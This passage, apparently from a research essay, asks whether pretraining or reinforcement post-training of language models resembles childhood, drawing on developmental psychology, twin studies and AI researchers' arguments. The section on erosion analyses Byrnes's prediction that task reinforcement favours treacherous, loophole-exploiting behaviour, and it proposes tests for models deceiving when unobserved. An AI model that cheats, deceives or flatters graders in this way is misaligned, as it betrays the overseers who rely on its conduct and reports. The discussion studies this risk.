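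This research supports the critics' claim that children learn by acting, but it does not fit well with their claim that post-training works the same way. The babies and preschoolers gave up reward to find things out. Reinforcement learning, as developers usually apply it to language models, gives no credit to a reply that scores badly but teaches the model something.

Toddlers also learn from actions they only watch. Yiu and colleagues report that two-year-olds who saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light, could then turn on the light the same way, but those who saw the car move on its own didn't learn to do so. Much pretraining text describes people's actions and the results, so this finding gives some support to the case for pretraining.

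### Graders and parents

In the standard form of training on human feedback, paid raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to predict which reply the raters would prefer. They then use that model's scores to train the assistant. This process differs from a parent's correction in at least four ways.

- **The grader is anonymous.** The scoring model blends the judgments of many strangers, and the assistant receives a number without a reason. A parent who objects to a lie usually explains why and can see whether the child has understood. In other cases the grader is a program that checks a task. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a whole supply chain of companies building exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. That is closer to job training than to upbringing.

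- **The relationship doesn't continue.** A child has reason to care what a parent thinks, because the same parent will be there tomorrow. Gopnik adds that a caregiver's presence encourages exploration. Young rats will approach a cue that predicts a shock, especially when their mother is near, and researchers have found something similar in preschoolers. A rater's approval of one reply has no bearing on how anyone treats the model afterwards.

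- **The model starts with an adult vocabulary.** A two-year-old hears "say sorry" while still learning what it means to hurt someone. By the time a model receives its first score, it has read a great many apologies. Patel points out that nobody knows how to train a model by reinforcement alone to solve olympiad problems, because it first needs what it learned from human text. Even Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, who modeled their experiment on how children learn language, used reinforcement to fine-tune existing language models. They rewarded a speaker model when a listener could answer questions from what it had said.

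- **The model doesn't remember the episodes.** Each prompt is a fresh start, and only the small changes to the parameters carry over. A child caught lying on Monday may find on Friday that a friend no longer believes them. In training, an episode normally ends with its score, so the model never meets a consequence that comes later.

The last difference may matter less than it seems, at least for memory. Adults remember almost nothing from before about the age of three, and few people conclude that those years had no effect on them. The adult vocabulary is a bigger problem for the comparison, because it allows the persona selection model to explain whatever post-training achieves as a choice among characters that pretraining had already formed. Defenders of the reinforcement view therefore need evidence that being scored on one's own conduct has effects that reading doesn't.

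### What the view predicts

If reinforcement shapes a model as childhood shapes a person, a small amount of it should change conduct in unrelated areas. A model rewarded for candor about poems should also become franker about business plans and quicker to admit mistakes in its own code. But the persona selection model also predicts this, as with the archaic bird names. A fairer test would follow the design of the babbling experiment. One copy of a model would learn from scores on its own replies, and a second copy would learn to imitate the high-scoring replies word for word. If learning from its own actions matters, candor should spread further in the first copy. Experiments that reward models for good conduct can help settle this question only if they include such a comparison.

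The second prediction is that these changes will survive later training. Sutton's own views offer little support for this, since he says that training a neural network on something new often damages what it learned before. But the changes should hold up better against later reinforcement than against later supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement can only reward replies the model writes, while supervised fine-tuning can train it to imitate replies it would rarely write. Suppose reinforcement has made flattery so rare that the model writes it once in 10,000 replies. If developers then start rewarding flattery, and the model writes four replies to each prompt, only about one prompt in 2,500 will produce a flattering reply to reward. Flattery would return faster if the judge gave partial credit for slightly warmer replies.

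The third prediction is that the model will come to seek whatever its graders approve. Turing described learning as a search for behavior "which will satisfy the teacher", and a model may be candid only because its teacher likes candor. To test this, researchers could tell a model trained for candor that its next grader prefers praise. A model that has learned to be candid should still say that the last verse is weak, while one that has learned to please should not.

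If the model does learn to please its graders, the second prediction needs to be revised. The model would be candid only as long as its graders valued candor, and its lasting disposition would be a wish for approval.

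## The case against both comparisons

Both views described so far assume that one stage of training corresponds to childhood, though they disagree about which. Some researchers doubt that any stage does. A child is born with drives and ways of learning that determine how its upbringing affects it, and these researchers see nothing in a model's training that works the same way.

### Imitating without wanting to

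Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist who studies the brain's reward system, makes one version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). When the word "truth" appears in a pretraining text, training makes the model more likely to write "truth" in that context. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behavior, because he thinks brains do nothing like it. A person listening to a friend predicts sounds, but speaking requires sending commands to the mouth and larynx, and no simple rule converts predicted sounds into those commands. A person can also predict the end of a cruel joke word for word without ever repeating it.

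Byrnes thinks people imitate one another because they want to, consciously or not, and he traces that desire to innate reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Pretraining doesn't depend on admiration in this way, so the model learns to write like both people.

Byrnes describes a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the wait is a few minutes and that nobody minds him being there. None of this is a reason to join the queue, unless the observer already likes ice cream. Most people would also feel sorry for Ahmed, or decide that the queue is for losers, because they have an inborn interest in other people and in fitting in. Beren Millidge's account of human values depends on the same interest, because approval can only make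 kindness attractive to a child who already cares about approval.

The argument counts against the reinforcement view too. Byrnes objects to the idea that parents train their children the way developers train a model. On his account, a child's reward function is in the child's own brain, and parents are part of the environment the child learns in. He compares them to people hired to play Go against a program that learns only from winning and losing. The players affect the program, but it doesn't copy them or take their advice, and it learns to exploit their weaknesses. If the players wanted it to play cautiously, about all they could do is lose on purpose whenever it did. A developer who wants candid replies, by contrast, gives them higher scores.

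Byrnes has also described what a child would be like if it learned only by prediction. Suppose a system learns to predict video from a family home. When the mother says "How are", it continues with "you doing, my sweet child?", because that is what comes next. It says "I'm hungry" when people in the house usually say so. If it had a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help predict what other people will say.

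One published reply to Byrnes is that prediction and desire are harder to separate in people than he allows. Police officers who expected to shoot have fired after the suspect surrendered. Drivers under stress steer into the obstacle they are staring at. Someone who learns in therapy that they lacked the right tools and weren't lazy may start to behave differently, as if they had been acting out a prediction about themselves. Byrnes answered that safety questions depend on how the whole algorithm works, and that finding one shared component does little to answer them.

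That answer is less satisfying when the question is where dispositions come from. If children partly do what they expect someone like them to do, then watching others can shape their conduct without much help from reward, and pretraining has at least a partial counterpart in childhood. The therapy example is the most relevant here, because the examples of the officers and drivers show only that a prediction can override what a person wants in an emergency, not that predictions form a person's character.

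### Pretraining as evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, compares pretraining to evolution, which happens long before childhood. He called it "our crappy evolution" in an October 2025 post that MarketNews reproduced. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can use a vast number of internet documents to set a model's billions of parameters so that later training doesn't have to start from nothing.

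Karpathy explained the idea in an interview that month, Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, too soon to have learned it by trial and error. Since language models get their starting abilities by imitating documents, Karpathy thinks of them as ghosts, not animals. He also doubts that people use much reinforcement learning outside motor skills such as shooting a basketball. If he is right, the comparison with reinforcement learning fits little of human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* because he finds that assuming people do learn this way gives better predictions about others and himself, but both men offer only impressions.

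Patel objected that evolution passes on very little knowledge. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain. (Three billion letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at the common 16 bits per parameter.) Evolution therefore seems to provide an algorithm for learning, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy granted that Patel was right to push back. He said that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and builds general machinery for recognizing and continuing patterns. Only building the machinery resembles evolution, and Karpathy would like to find ways to remove much of the knowledge.

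If pretraining is like a model's inherited nature and later training is like its upbringing, two assistants built from the same base model are like the identical twins raised apart in some twin studies. Part of what a child inherits is a way of responding to upbringing. Genes may make a child care about a parent's disappointment, for example, though they don't make the child honest. Changes to the pretraining text should therefore alter how readily a model responds to later training, as well as how it behaves beforehand. Researchers could test this by giving two differently pretrained models the same small amount of training in candor and measuring how much each one changes. If the two start out equally candid and one changes much more, pretraining has produced something like a temperament.

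Byrnes describes human development as a two-step process in which evolution designs innate drives, such as hunger, and those drives then shape a person's desires over a lifetime. The comparison between evolution and pretraining is incomplete because pretraining doesn't install a reward function for the later stages to use. Developers supply that from outside. Pretraining still influences the reward to some extent when developers use another language model as the judge, because that model's judgments come partly from its own pretraining.

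In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Patel suggested two human analogs for pretraining to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: the first 13 to 18 years of life and three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw some resemblance to each but thought that pretraining has no real human analog. He said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows far less, yet knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

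As for evolution, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people judge how well a course of action is going before they see how it ends, and that evolution built this in. He thinks a model might learn something equivalent from text, but that this isn't obvious. One patient, recalled from memory, is weak evidence for a theory of emotion. The case does show why it matters what evolution passed on, because the man kept his knowledge but lost most of his ability to act on it.

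### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, criticized the idea of raising an AI system long before language models existed. *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) retells a story from a television show in which a spaceship's crew captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries a lever off the alien bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to give an AI system kind but occasionally strict parents make the captain's mistake, because they copy the parents' kindness, which is only the lever, without the machinery in the child that responds to it.

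Yudkowsky argues mainly from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more complicated genes than one that always has a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense cold and trigger fur growth. Onlookers credit the weather because they see it change and the coat appear. In the same way, people credit parents for how children turn out, because parents vary while children's brains are built alike. Yudkowsky's example of trying to raise a fish as a Mormon illustrates that upbringing can only have this effect on a brain built to respond to it.

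Yudkowsky's best evidence about children is creole languages. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without proper grammar go on to speak a language with proper grammar. They can't have absorbed that grammar from what they heard, so some of it must come from how they learn. Yudkowsky concludes that a program built to maximize the number of paperclips would still do so after a loving upbringing. He adds that building a program that is always kind would be easier than building one that becomes kind when treated well, so anyone who could build the second could build the first and skip the upbringing.

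This is a strong argument against raising a program with no human responses in it, but a pretrained language model has learned from text full of people reacting to praise, insults and betrayal. It can reproduce many of those reactions when it plays a character, so some of the mechanisms that upbringing relies on are already present. Yudkowsky held to his view in a later dialogue with the blogger Scott Alexander, saying that raising a child sets off complicated, particular mechanisms and that nobody should expect the same result from AI systems built in anything like the present way.

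He still seems partly right, because the reactions a model has learned from text operate within a conversation, whereas a training step changes the parameters directly. Suppose a user in a training prompt praises the model warmly, but the judge scores the reply below the group's average. The training step makes that reply less likely, however a person would have responded to the praise. There is also little reason to expect training to have the side effects that an upbringing has on people, such as resentment in a model that gets many low scores. If a model does start to act resentful, the more likely explanation is that something in its training made a resentful character more probable.

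### Counting the bits

Byrnes denies that pretraining and childhood are similar processes, but his view of the role pretraining plays is close to that of people who call it the model's childhood. He thinks nearly everything a current language model does competently comes from imitating people, and that humanlike desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behavior the model imitates.

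His argument for this uses rough numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. Byrnes guesses how likely the model is to write a correct proof at four points in its training. The amount of selection that a stage contributes, in bits, is

log₂(probability after the stage / probability before it)

so that each doubling of the probability counts as one bit.

| Point in training | Probability of a correct proof | Bits added |
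|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes 156 bits and all the reinforcement learning about 8. Byrnes says that imitation accounts for 99 percent of the explanation for the model's output, but his own numbers give 95 percent. The difference hardly matters, since he describes the example as somewhat made up, and a more realistic starting point would favor him. A model with random parameters spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular string of ten tokens is 10⁻⁵⁰, the starting point in his example, and proofs are much longer. For a particular proof of 500 tokens, the chance would be 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, and pretraining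 would account for about 8,300 bits.

That adjustment also shows that most of the bits the method counts go toward spelling, grammar and the ordinary language of mathematics, which a wrong proof needs as much as a right one. The same is true of values. A candid reply about a poem and a flattering one of the same length both need hundreds of bits of English. Pretraining provides all of them, but they don't make one reply more likely than the other.

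A disposition depends on the odds between the two. In a model with random parameters, the odds are about 1 to 1. If pretraining leaves the odds of critic to flatterer at 1 to 9, as in the earlier example, it has contributed 3.2 bits toward flattery. If post-training then brings the odds to 9 to 1, it has contributed 6.3 bits toward candor, twice as much. Byrnes's method would still give pretraining well over 95 percent of the credit for a candid reply, even though pretraining had shifted the odds toward flattery.

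His numbers are therefore good evidence about where skills come from but poor evidence about values. They also don't set a limit on what post-training can do. In the earlier illustration, 13 examples, amounting to about 20 bits, were enough to make a one-in-a-million character the most probable one.

Byrnes makes a better argument, close to the persona selection model, that post-training selects among whole patterns of human behavior. He points out that reinforcement on human feedback is usually gentle. Developers often penalize the model more the further its probabilities move from their pretrained values, because otherwise it may drift into nonsense that happens to score well. But as with personas, nobody can measure the patterns in advance, and Byrnes notes that models don't always generalize as people would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, and much of the training text is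 fiction or raw data instead of ordinary human conduct.

The balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning may also be changing. Sutskever said in November 2025 that, judging by talk online, developers were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. More computing power doesn't necessarily mean more influence, since he and Byrnes both think that most of it goes into generating long attempts, each of which teaches the model little. But when Byrnes repeated in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, a commenter replied that the growing share of reinforcement learning should make him less certain. That seems right, and Byrnes's own theory explains why the share matters.

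### The prediction of erosion

Byrnes sees only two ways for an AI system to do impressive things reliably. It can imitate people who do them, or it can search for actions that bring about a result, which he calls consequentialism. A system that imitates people tends to pick up ordinary decency, because most people whose kindness appears in text aren't plotting anything. A system that searches for results has no such tendency, and will deceive whenever deception works unless something in the reward prevents it.

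Byrnes uses this to predict the order in which a model's conduct changes. He divides its behavior after pretraining into three kinds. Some of it is nice and stays nice when circumstances change. A much smaller part is nice only until the model can gain by betrayal. The rest is grumpy or incoherent. He expects training on human feedback to remove most of the grumpy and incoherent behavior, but raters can't tell the two nice kinds apart, so the ratio between them stays the same. Reinforcement for success at tasks then favors whatever works, so the treacherous kind grows.

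He gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how the process could compound. Suppose pretraining leaves 40 percent reliably decent behavior, 4 percent treacherous behavior and 56 percent other behavior. Removing the other behavior leaves 91 percent decent and 9 percent treacherous, still a ratio of 10 to 1. Now suppose that treacherous behavior succeeds at 60 percent of tasks and decent behavior at 50 percent, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of treacherous over decent behavior by the ratio of their success rates, which is 1.2. The two would be equally common after about 13 rounds. If developers fixed most of the loopholes, so that treacherous behavior succeeded 51 percent of the time, it would take about 117 rounds.

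Byrnes argues that developers make a model less decent as they make it more competent. He expects them to reduce the loss of decency for each gain in competence by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he says he doesn't know whether the loss can fall to zero. In the example, it falls to zero when cheating succeeds only as often as honest work. If cheating succeeds less often, the same arithmetic makes the model more decent with each round. Byrnes is pessimistic because a system willing to do anything has more options than one that isn't, whatever the task. But a training exercise can only reward the options it contains, and most exercises don't offer the chance to betray anyone.

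The commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay also suggested that a model that learns to pursue results might keep humanlike goals, because the pursuit grows out of imitating people, who can want things without becoming ruthless. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years to develop new science. To make progress, they would have to keep what works and discard the rest, until little of what they had learned in pretraining still influenced them. This explains how erosion could end, but gives little indication of how fast it would happen in a model that developers train for a few months.

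Measuring the speed would require copies of one model from several points in a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with no training in good conduct. Researchers would give each copy chances to cheat or deceive, with no sign that anyone was checking. If Byrnes is right, decency will decline from one copy to the next, most steeply where the training tasks have loopholes. A second run with the loopholes closed would help to show whether gaining competence itself makes a model less decent. If decency declined just as much in that run, his pessimism would have strong support, and if it held steady, carelessly designed tasks would be to blame for the first decline.

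## How much children learn by watching and how much by correction

People who compare reinforcement learning to childhood assume that children learn mainly by acting and being corrected, while those who compare pretraining to childhood assume that children take in much of their character by observing other people. Psychologists and anthropologists have tested parts of both assumptions. Some of their experiments also separate interaction from correction, because a baby can learn a lot from someone who plays with them without ever correcting them.

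### Acquiring an act and performing it

In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable clown called a Bobo doll. According to Simply Psychology's *Bandura’s Bobo Doll Experiment on Social Learning*, the film lasted five minutes and had three endings. One group saw a second adult reward the attacker with sweets, a drink and praise. Another group saw the attacker scolded and spanked. The third group saw no consequences for the attacker.

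Each child then played alone in a room with a Bobo doll. Children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacker's acts than the other two groups, which behaved much alike, and the gap was widest among girls. Every child could then earn juice and stickers by reproducing the attack. All three groups did about equally well, so the children who had seen the punishment must have learned the attack about as well as the others.

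In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) distinguishes learning a behavior, which a child can do by watching, from performing it, which depends partly on the consequences the child expects. Bandura concludes that reward is a powerful way to regulate behavior already learned but an inefficient way to create new behavior. For example, nobody could teach grammar to a child who had never heard speech by rewarding random sounds. Reinforcement learning in language models has a similar limit, because it can only reward replies that the model already writes.

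This looks like the persona selection model, in which pretraining supplies the characters and post-training chooses among them. In Bandura's experiment, though, observation affected what the children did as well as what they knew how to do. The groups differed before anyone had rewarded or punished the children, because each group had seen something different happen to the attacker. Direct reward came only in the second part, where it erased the difference.

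The children Bandura describes were also more selective than a model in pretraining. He argues that people learn most from those they spend time with, those whose behavior gets results and those they find appealing. In pretraining, every token counts equally, whoever wrote it. The difference is smaller when something holds a child's whole attention. In one experiment Bandura describes, children who watched a screen in a darkened room learned as much without the promise of a reward for copying as with it.

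The 1965 experiment shows that children can learn new acts without practicing them, but it is much weaker evidence about character. Bandura tested the children soon after the film, and a Bobo doll is a toy made for hitting. Simply Psychology cites a later finding by Cumberbatch that children who had never played with such a doll were five times as likely to copy the attack as those who had, so some of the copying may have come from curiosity about a new toy.

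### Working out rules from examples

Moral rules are harder to learn from examples than a physical action such as a punch, because examples rarely show how far a rule extends. If a child sees an adult scold someone for breaking a cup, the rule might forbid only breaking cups, or also letting a cup fall when one could have caught it.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues showed participants examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then asked them to judge new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, reports that when the examples showed people causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to others who caused similar outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent one. They applied it to failures to prevent an outcome only if the examples included such failures. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based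 rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example of someone deliberately causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer a rule about acts.

Nichols and colleagues explain this with the size principle, a consequence of Bayesian updating. Suppose a rule forbids either ten acts or those ten acts and ten omissions. If examples are drawn at random from whatever the rule forbids, a particular act has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. Each example of an act therefore doubles the odds of the narrow rule, and four multiply them by 16. The learner can conclude that the rule doesn't cover omissions without anyone saying so.

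Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the principle on a different question, namely whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In all but one version of the island, every inhabitant was either a Hibble or a Glerk. The version with the smallest minority had 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, and 7 of the Glerks and 28 of the Hibbles wore ribbons. Participants then saw four Glerks with ribbons, each labeled "This is against the rule."

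If the rule applies only to Glerks, there are 7 possible violators, and if it applies to everyone, there are 35. Each example therefore multiplies the odds of the Glerks-only rule by about 5, and four examples multiply them by about 625. When the examples come from a group that makes up 80 percent of the island, each one multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by only 35/28, or 1.25, and four multiply them by about 2.4. Starting from even odds, an ideal learner would be 99.8 percent sure of the narrow rule in the first case and 71 percent sure in the second.

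Real people moved in the same direction, but much less. When the examples showed the small group, adults confined the rule to that group in 54 percent of usable trials, compared with 43 percent when the examples showed the large group. Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight took group size into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone. Both adults and children preferred inclusive rules more than an unbiased statistical learner would.

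These learners saw other people break a rule and heard that it was a violation, but were never corrected for anything they did themselves. Pretraining text is full of similar examples. Partington and colleagues also cite research on conversations between parents and young children, which found that explicit moral instruction is rare and usually consists of "no!" or "don't!" If so, children must infer most of the content of their moral rules, even when they are corrected often.

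Inferring a rule is not the same as internalizing it. One objection in the blog post is that learners who only copy the scope of the rules they meet cannot improve them. A law that lets men vote but not women is easy to learn from examples, but anyone who asks what voting rights are for will struggle to find a purpose that applies only to men. In the post's account, people grow morally by reflecting on the purposes of rules they have already learned. The experiments did not test reflection, and it is not obvious that reward or more examples would produce it.

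### Learning by joining in

Much of the research on correction comes from Western families, where adults talk to and teach children a lot. But in *The Anthropology of Childhood* (2008), the anthropologist David Lancy argues that in most societies adults seldom teach children deliberately. Children watch adults work, imitate the work in play and then take on real chores, starting with easy ones such as carrying small loads.

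Barbara Rogoff, a psychologist who has worked for decades with Maya families in Guatemala, calls a similar pattern learning by observing and pitching in. Maricela Correa-Chávez and Rogoff tested one part of it in a 2009 study of children aged 5 to 11. Each child waited with a toy while an adult showed a sibling how to build a different one. Children from traditional Maya families, whose mothers had little Western schooling, paid closer attention to the sibling's lesson and learned more from it than European American children did. They also learned more than children from Maya families with extensive schooling, so the difference seems to come from how the children grew up.

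Researchers disagree about whether teaching is rare. Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette (2016) examined videos of babies among the Aka, a foraging people in central Africa, and found several kinds of teaching. Lancy's argument is easier to defend if it is about formal lessons than if it covers every gesture that helps a baby learn.

These childhoods resemble pretraining more than the critics' picture of childhood does, because the children learn a great deal from activity that nobody directs at them. But they also expect to do the work themselves. A girl who has watched her mother make tortillas will soon make some, and whether they fall apart gives her feedback even if her mother doesn't comment. A model in pretraining never takes over the tasks it reads about, so the resemblance extends only to learning by watching.

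### A live speaker and a recording

Babies under about six months can hear differences between sounds in many languages, but they lose much of this ability for foreign sounds between six and twelve months. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a little exposure to Mandarin could reverse the loss in American babies.

Researchers randomly assigned 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes to hear Mandarin or English. Native speakers read to the babies from picture books and played with them, making eye contact and using their names. Each baby was scheduled for 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. The babies in the Mandarin group heard about 33,000 syllables on average. Of the 32 babies, 21 finished the sessions and the testing.

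The test used two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. Babies first learned that when a repeated sound changed, turning their head would make a mechanical toy move. The researchers then counted how often each baby turned at the right times. The Mandarin group was right 65.7 percent of the time and the English group 56.7 percent; guessing would give 50 percent. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Babies tested up to 12 days after their last session did no worse than those tested sooner.

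A second experiment gave another 32 babies the same speakers and material on DVD, half with pictures and sound and half with sound alone. The recordings had no effect on these babies, although about five hours with a live person had affected the babies in the first experiment.

This is good evidence that children learn socially, but not that they learn from correction. During the sessions, the speakers did not reward the babies for telling the consonants apart or correct them when they failed to. The babies were rewarded only in the test, and the English group got those rewards too. The live speaker may instead have drawn closer attention from the babies or given them some sign of what the speech referred to.

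Older children can learn from a screen. In a 1963 study described by Simply Psychology, Bandura and his co-workers showed children an attack on a Bobo doll, either live, on film, or by an adult dressed as a cartoon cat. Children in all three groups were about twice as aggressive as children who saw no attack. They were several years older than the babies Kuhl and colleagues studied, and a few punches are much easier to follow than tens of thousands of foreign syllables. Kuhl and colleagues also note that babies have learned from recordings in studies that used a small number of artificial syllables.

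Like the recordings in the babbling experiment, the DVDs resemble pretraining, so the Mandarin experiment also counts against the idea that pretraining works the way a baby learns. But language models plainly do learn from recorded language, so a process that would fail in a nine-month-old can still be important in a model.

### How often children are corrected

The critics' claim about correction is partly a claim about quantity, and one can estimate the quantities. The 6.9-billion-parameter model that Tice and colleagues trained is a convenient case because they report the amounts. It read 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, and preference optimization then used 270,000 pairs of replies. That is one pair for every 2 million tokens or so:

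550,000,000,000 / 270,000 ≈ 2,040,000

For children, the best-known figures come from *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* (1995), by Betty Hart and Todd Risley. They recorded 42 families at home for an hour a month, from before the child's first birthday until about age three. They counted the words that parents said to the child, as well as approvals such as "that's right" and prohibitions such as "stop that." The last column below shows the number of words per approval or prohibition.

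| Families | Words per hour | Approvals per hour | Prohibitions per hour | Words per approval or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 2,153 | 32 | 5 | 58 |
| Working-class | 1,251 | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| On welfare | 616 | 5 | 11 | 39 |

At the typical four tokens for every three words, a child hears one approval or prohibition for every 51 to 88 tokens. Per token, feedback is therefore 23,000 to 40,000 times as frequent in these homes as in the model's training.

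The figures for children have serious weaknesses. Only six of the families were on welfare, and an observer in the living room may have changed how parents spoke. Hart and Risley also left out much of the speech children hear from other people. Douglas Sperry, Linda Sperry and Peggy Miller (2019) found that counting several caregivers and overheard talk raises the totals considerably, especially for poorer children. Even if children heard ten times as many words, with no more feedback, the model's feedback would still be more than 2,000 times sparser than theirs.

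A more serious problem is that approvals and prohibitions are often not about character. A parent may say "good girl" when a child eats her peas, or "don't" when she reaches for an electric socket. If only one in a hundred concerned honesty or kindness, the gap would shrink to between 230 and 400. On the other hand, the counts from the recordings leave out smiles, frowns and a friend walking away, from which a child also learns something about what they have done, and the model's pairs are not all about character either.

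The child and the model differ much less in total feedback than in feedback per word. If a child is awake for 100 hours a week, or 20,800 hours in four years, then at the rates in the table the child would hear between 333,000 and 770,000 approvals and prohibitions, roughly one to three times the number of the model's preference pairs. The child would also hear 13 to 45 million words, while the model read about 410 billion. Nearly all the difference in feedback per word therefore comes from how much the model reads. Stöpler and colleagues cite research suggesting that most children hear no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, which is less than 1/4,000 of what this model read.

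The calculation supports the critics' view of the process, but it is much weaker evidence about which stage determines dispositions. If the earlier illustration of Bayesian updating is right, a small number of well-chosen examples can outweigh a strong starting tendency, so a few hundred thousand corrections could be enough to determine dispositions however much text came first.

### Small models trained on dialogue and reward

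Researchers have tried to make the training of small language models more like a human childhood. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) describes a 135-million-parameter model trained on 10 million words of real conversation between children and caregivers. Each training example was three consecutive turns. In one, a mother asks where the kitty is and the child answers "all gone."

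Training on dialogue made the model better at conversation but worse at grammar than a conventional model. On a standard grammar test, in which a model has to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, it scored 56 percent, against 72 percent for the conventional model and 50 percent for guessing. Given a caregiver's remark, it preferred the child's real reply to a random one of the same length 64.3 percent of the time, against 58.1 percent for the conventional model.

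Padovani and colleagues then tried two kinds of feedback. For preference optimization, they used 18,000 pairs of replies, with a child's actual reply marked as better than a random one. This raised the conversation score to 68.4 percent and barely changed the grammar score. For reinforcement learning, they scored the model's replies to caregivers' remarks. They tried four scoring methods, including word overlap with a larger model's reply and a rating from a model acting as judge. Under all four, the conversation score fell slightly, to between 60.6 and 63.7 percent, and grammar didn't improve meaningfully.

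Three of those four scoring methods used 220,000 caregiver remarks, or about one scored reply for every 45 of the 10 million words of pretraining text, which is within the range that Hart and Risley recorded. Feedback about as dense as a real child receives therefore did not give this model what children get from it. However, a larger model's idea of how a child should answer is a poor substitute for a mother who wants to know the answer, and the feedback came after pretraining instead of alongside it.

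Stöpler and colleagues had a speaker model summarize passages for a listener model and rewarded it for making itself understood. When they also penalized length, the speaker dropped small words such as "the" and became worse at judging which sentences were grammatical. A penalty based on how improbable the summary was to the listener model kept the speaker's grammar close to what it had been, but no version improved the speaker's grammar. Padovani and colleagues describe two related studies. In one, a model rewarded for avoiding remarks that would make a parent ask for clarification produced fewer ungrammatical sentences but gained little or nothing on grammar tests. In the other, a student model whose reward depended on comparison with a more advanced teacher model learned words better than conventional models did.

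Most of this fits Bandura's distinction, because reward changed the models' output more reliably than their knowledge. But the experiments concern language, and a child's grammar and honesty may come from different sources. None of these studies tested whether rewarding a model for being understood also made it more considerate.

### How long parents' influence lasts

A comparison between childhood and a training stage is only useful if childhood leaves lasting dispositions, and much of the discussion assumes that parents are responsible for them. Twin studies cast some doubt on this. They compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins are equally affected by growing up in the same home, the variation in a trait divides as follows:

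genes = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

shared environment = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

Twin studies attribute the variation that genes and shared environment don't explain to the nonshared environment, which includes measurement error and everything else that makes siblings in the same home different. For many personality traits, the correlations are about 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Under the standard formulas, genes then account for about 50 percent of the variation, the shared environment for almost none and the nonshared environment for about 50 percent. Thomas Bouchard and colleagues (1990) found that identical twins raised apart were as alike on a personality questionnaire as those raised together, with average correlations of 0.50 and 0.49.

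The home influences conduct more than it influences scores on personality questionnaires. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behavior. They attributed 16 percent of the variation to the shared environment, which includes the neighborhood and school as well as the home, and 43 percent to the nonshared environment.

In *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (1995), Judith Rich Harris proposed a group socialization theory, in which children learn separately how to behave at home and how to behave outside it. They learn the outside version mainly from groups of other children, and they carry that version, rather than the home version, into adulthood. Harris pointed to the children of immigrants, who typically end up with their friends' accent instead of their parents'. Siblings also differ a great deal, even though parents tend to bring up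 their children in broadly similar ways.

W. Andrew Collins, Eleanor Maccoby and colleagues replied in *Contemporary Research on Parenting* (2000) that twin studies can miss the effects of parenting. If a strict father makes one child obedient and another rebellious, his strictness makes the siblings less alike, and the formulas count that effect as nonshared environment. Parents also choose where the family lives, which affects whom the children befriend. Collins and colleagues cited experiments that randomly assigned some parents to training in gentler or more consistent discipline. The parenting improved, and so did the children's behavior. Harris answered that such programs mostly change how children behave toward their parents.

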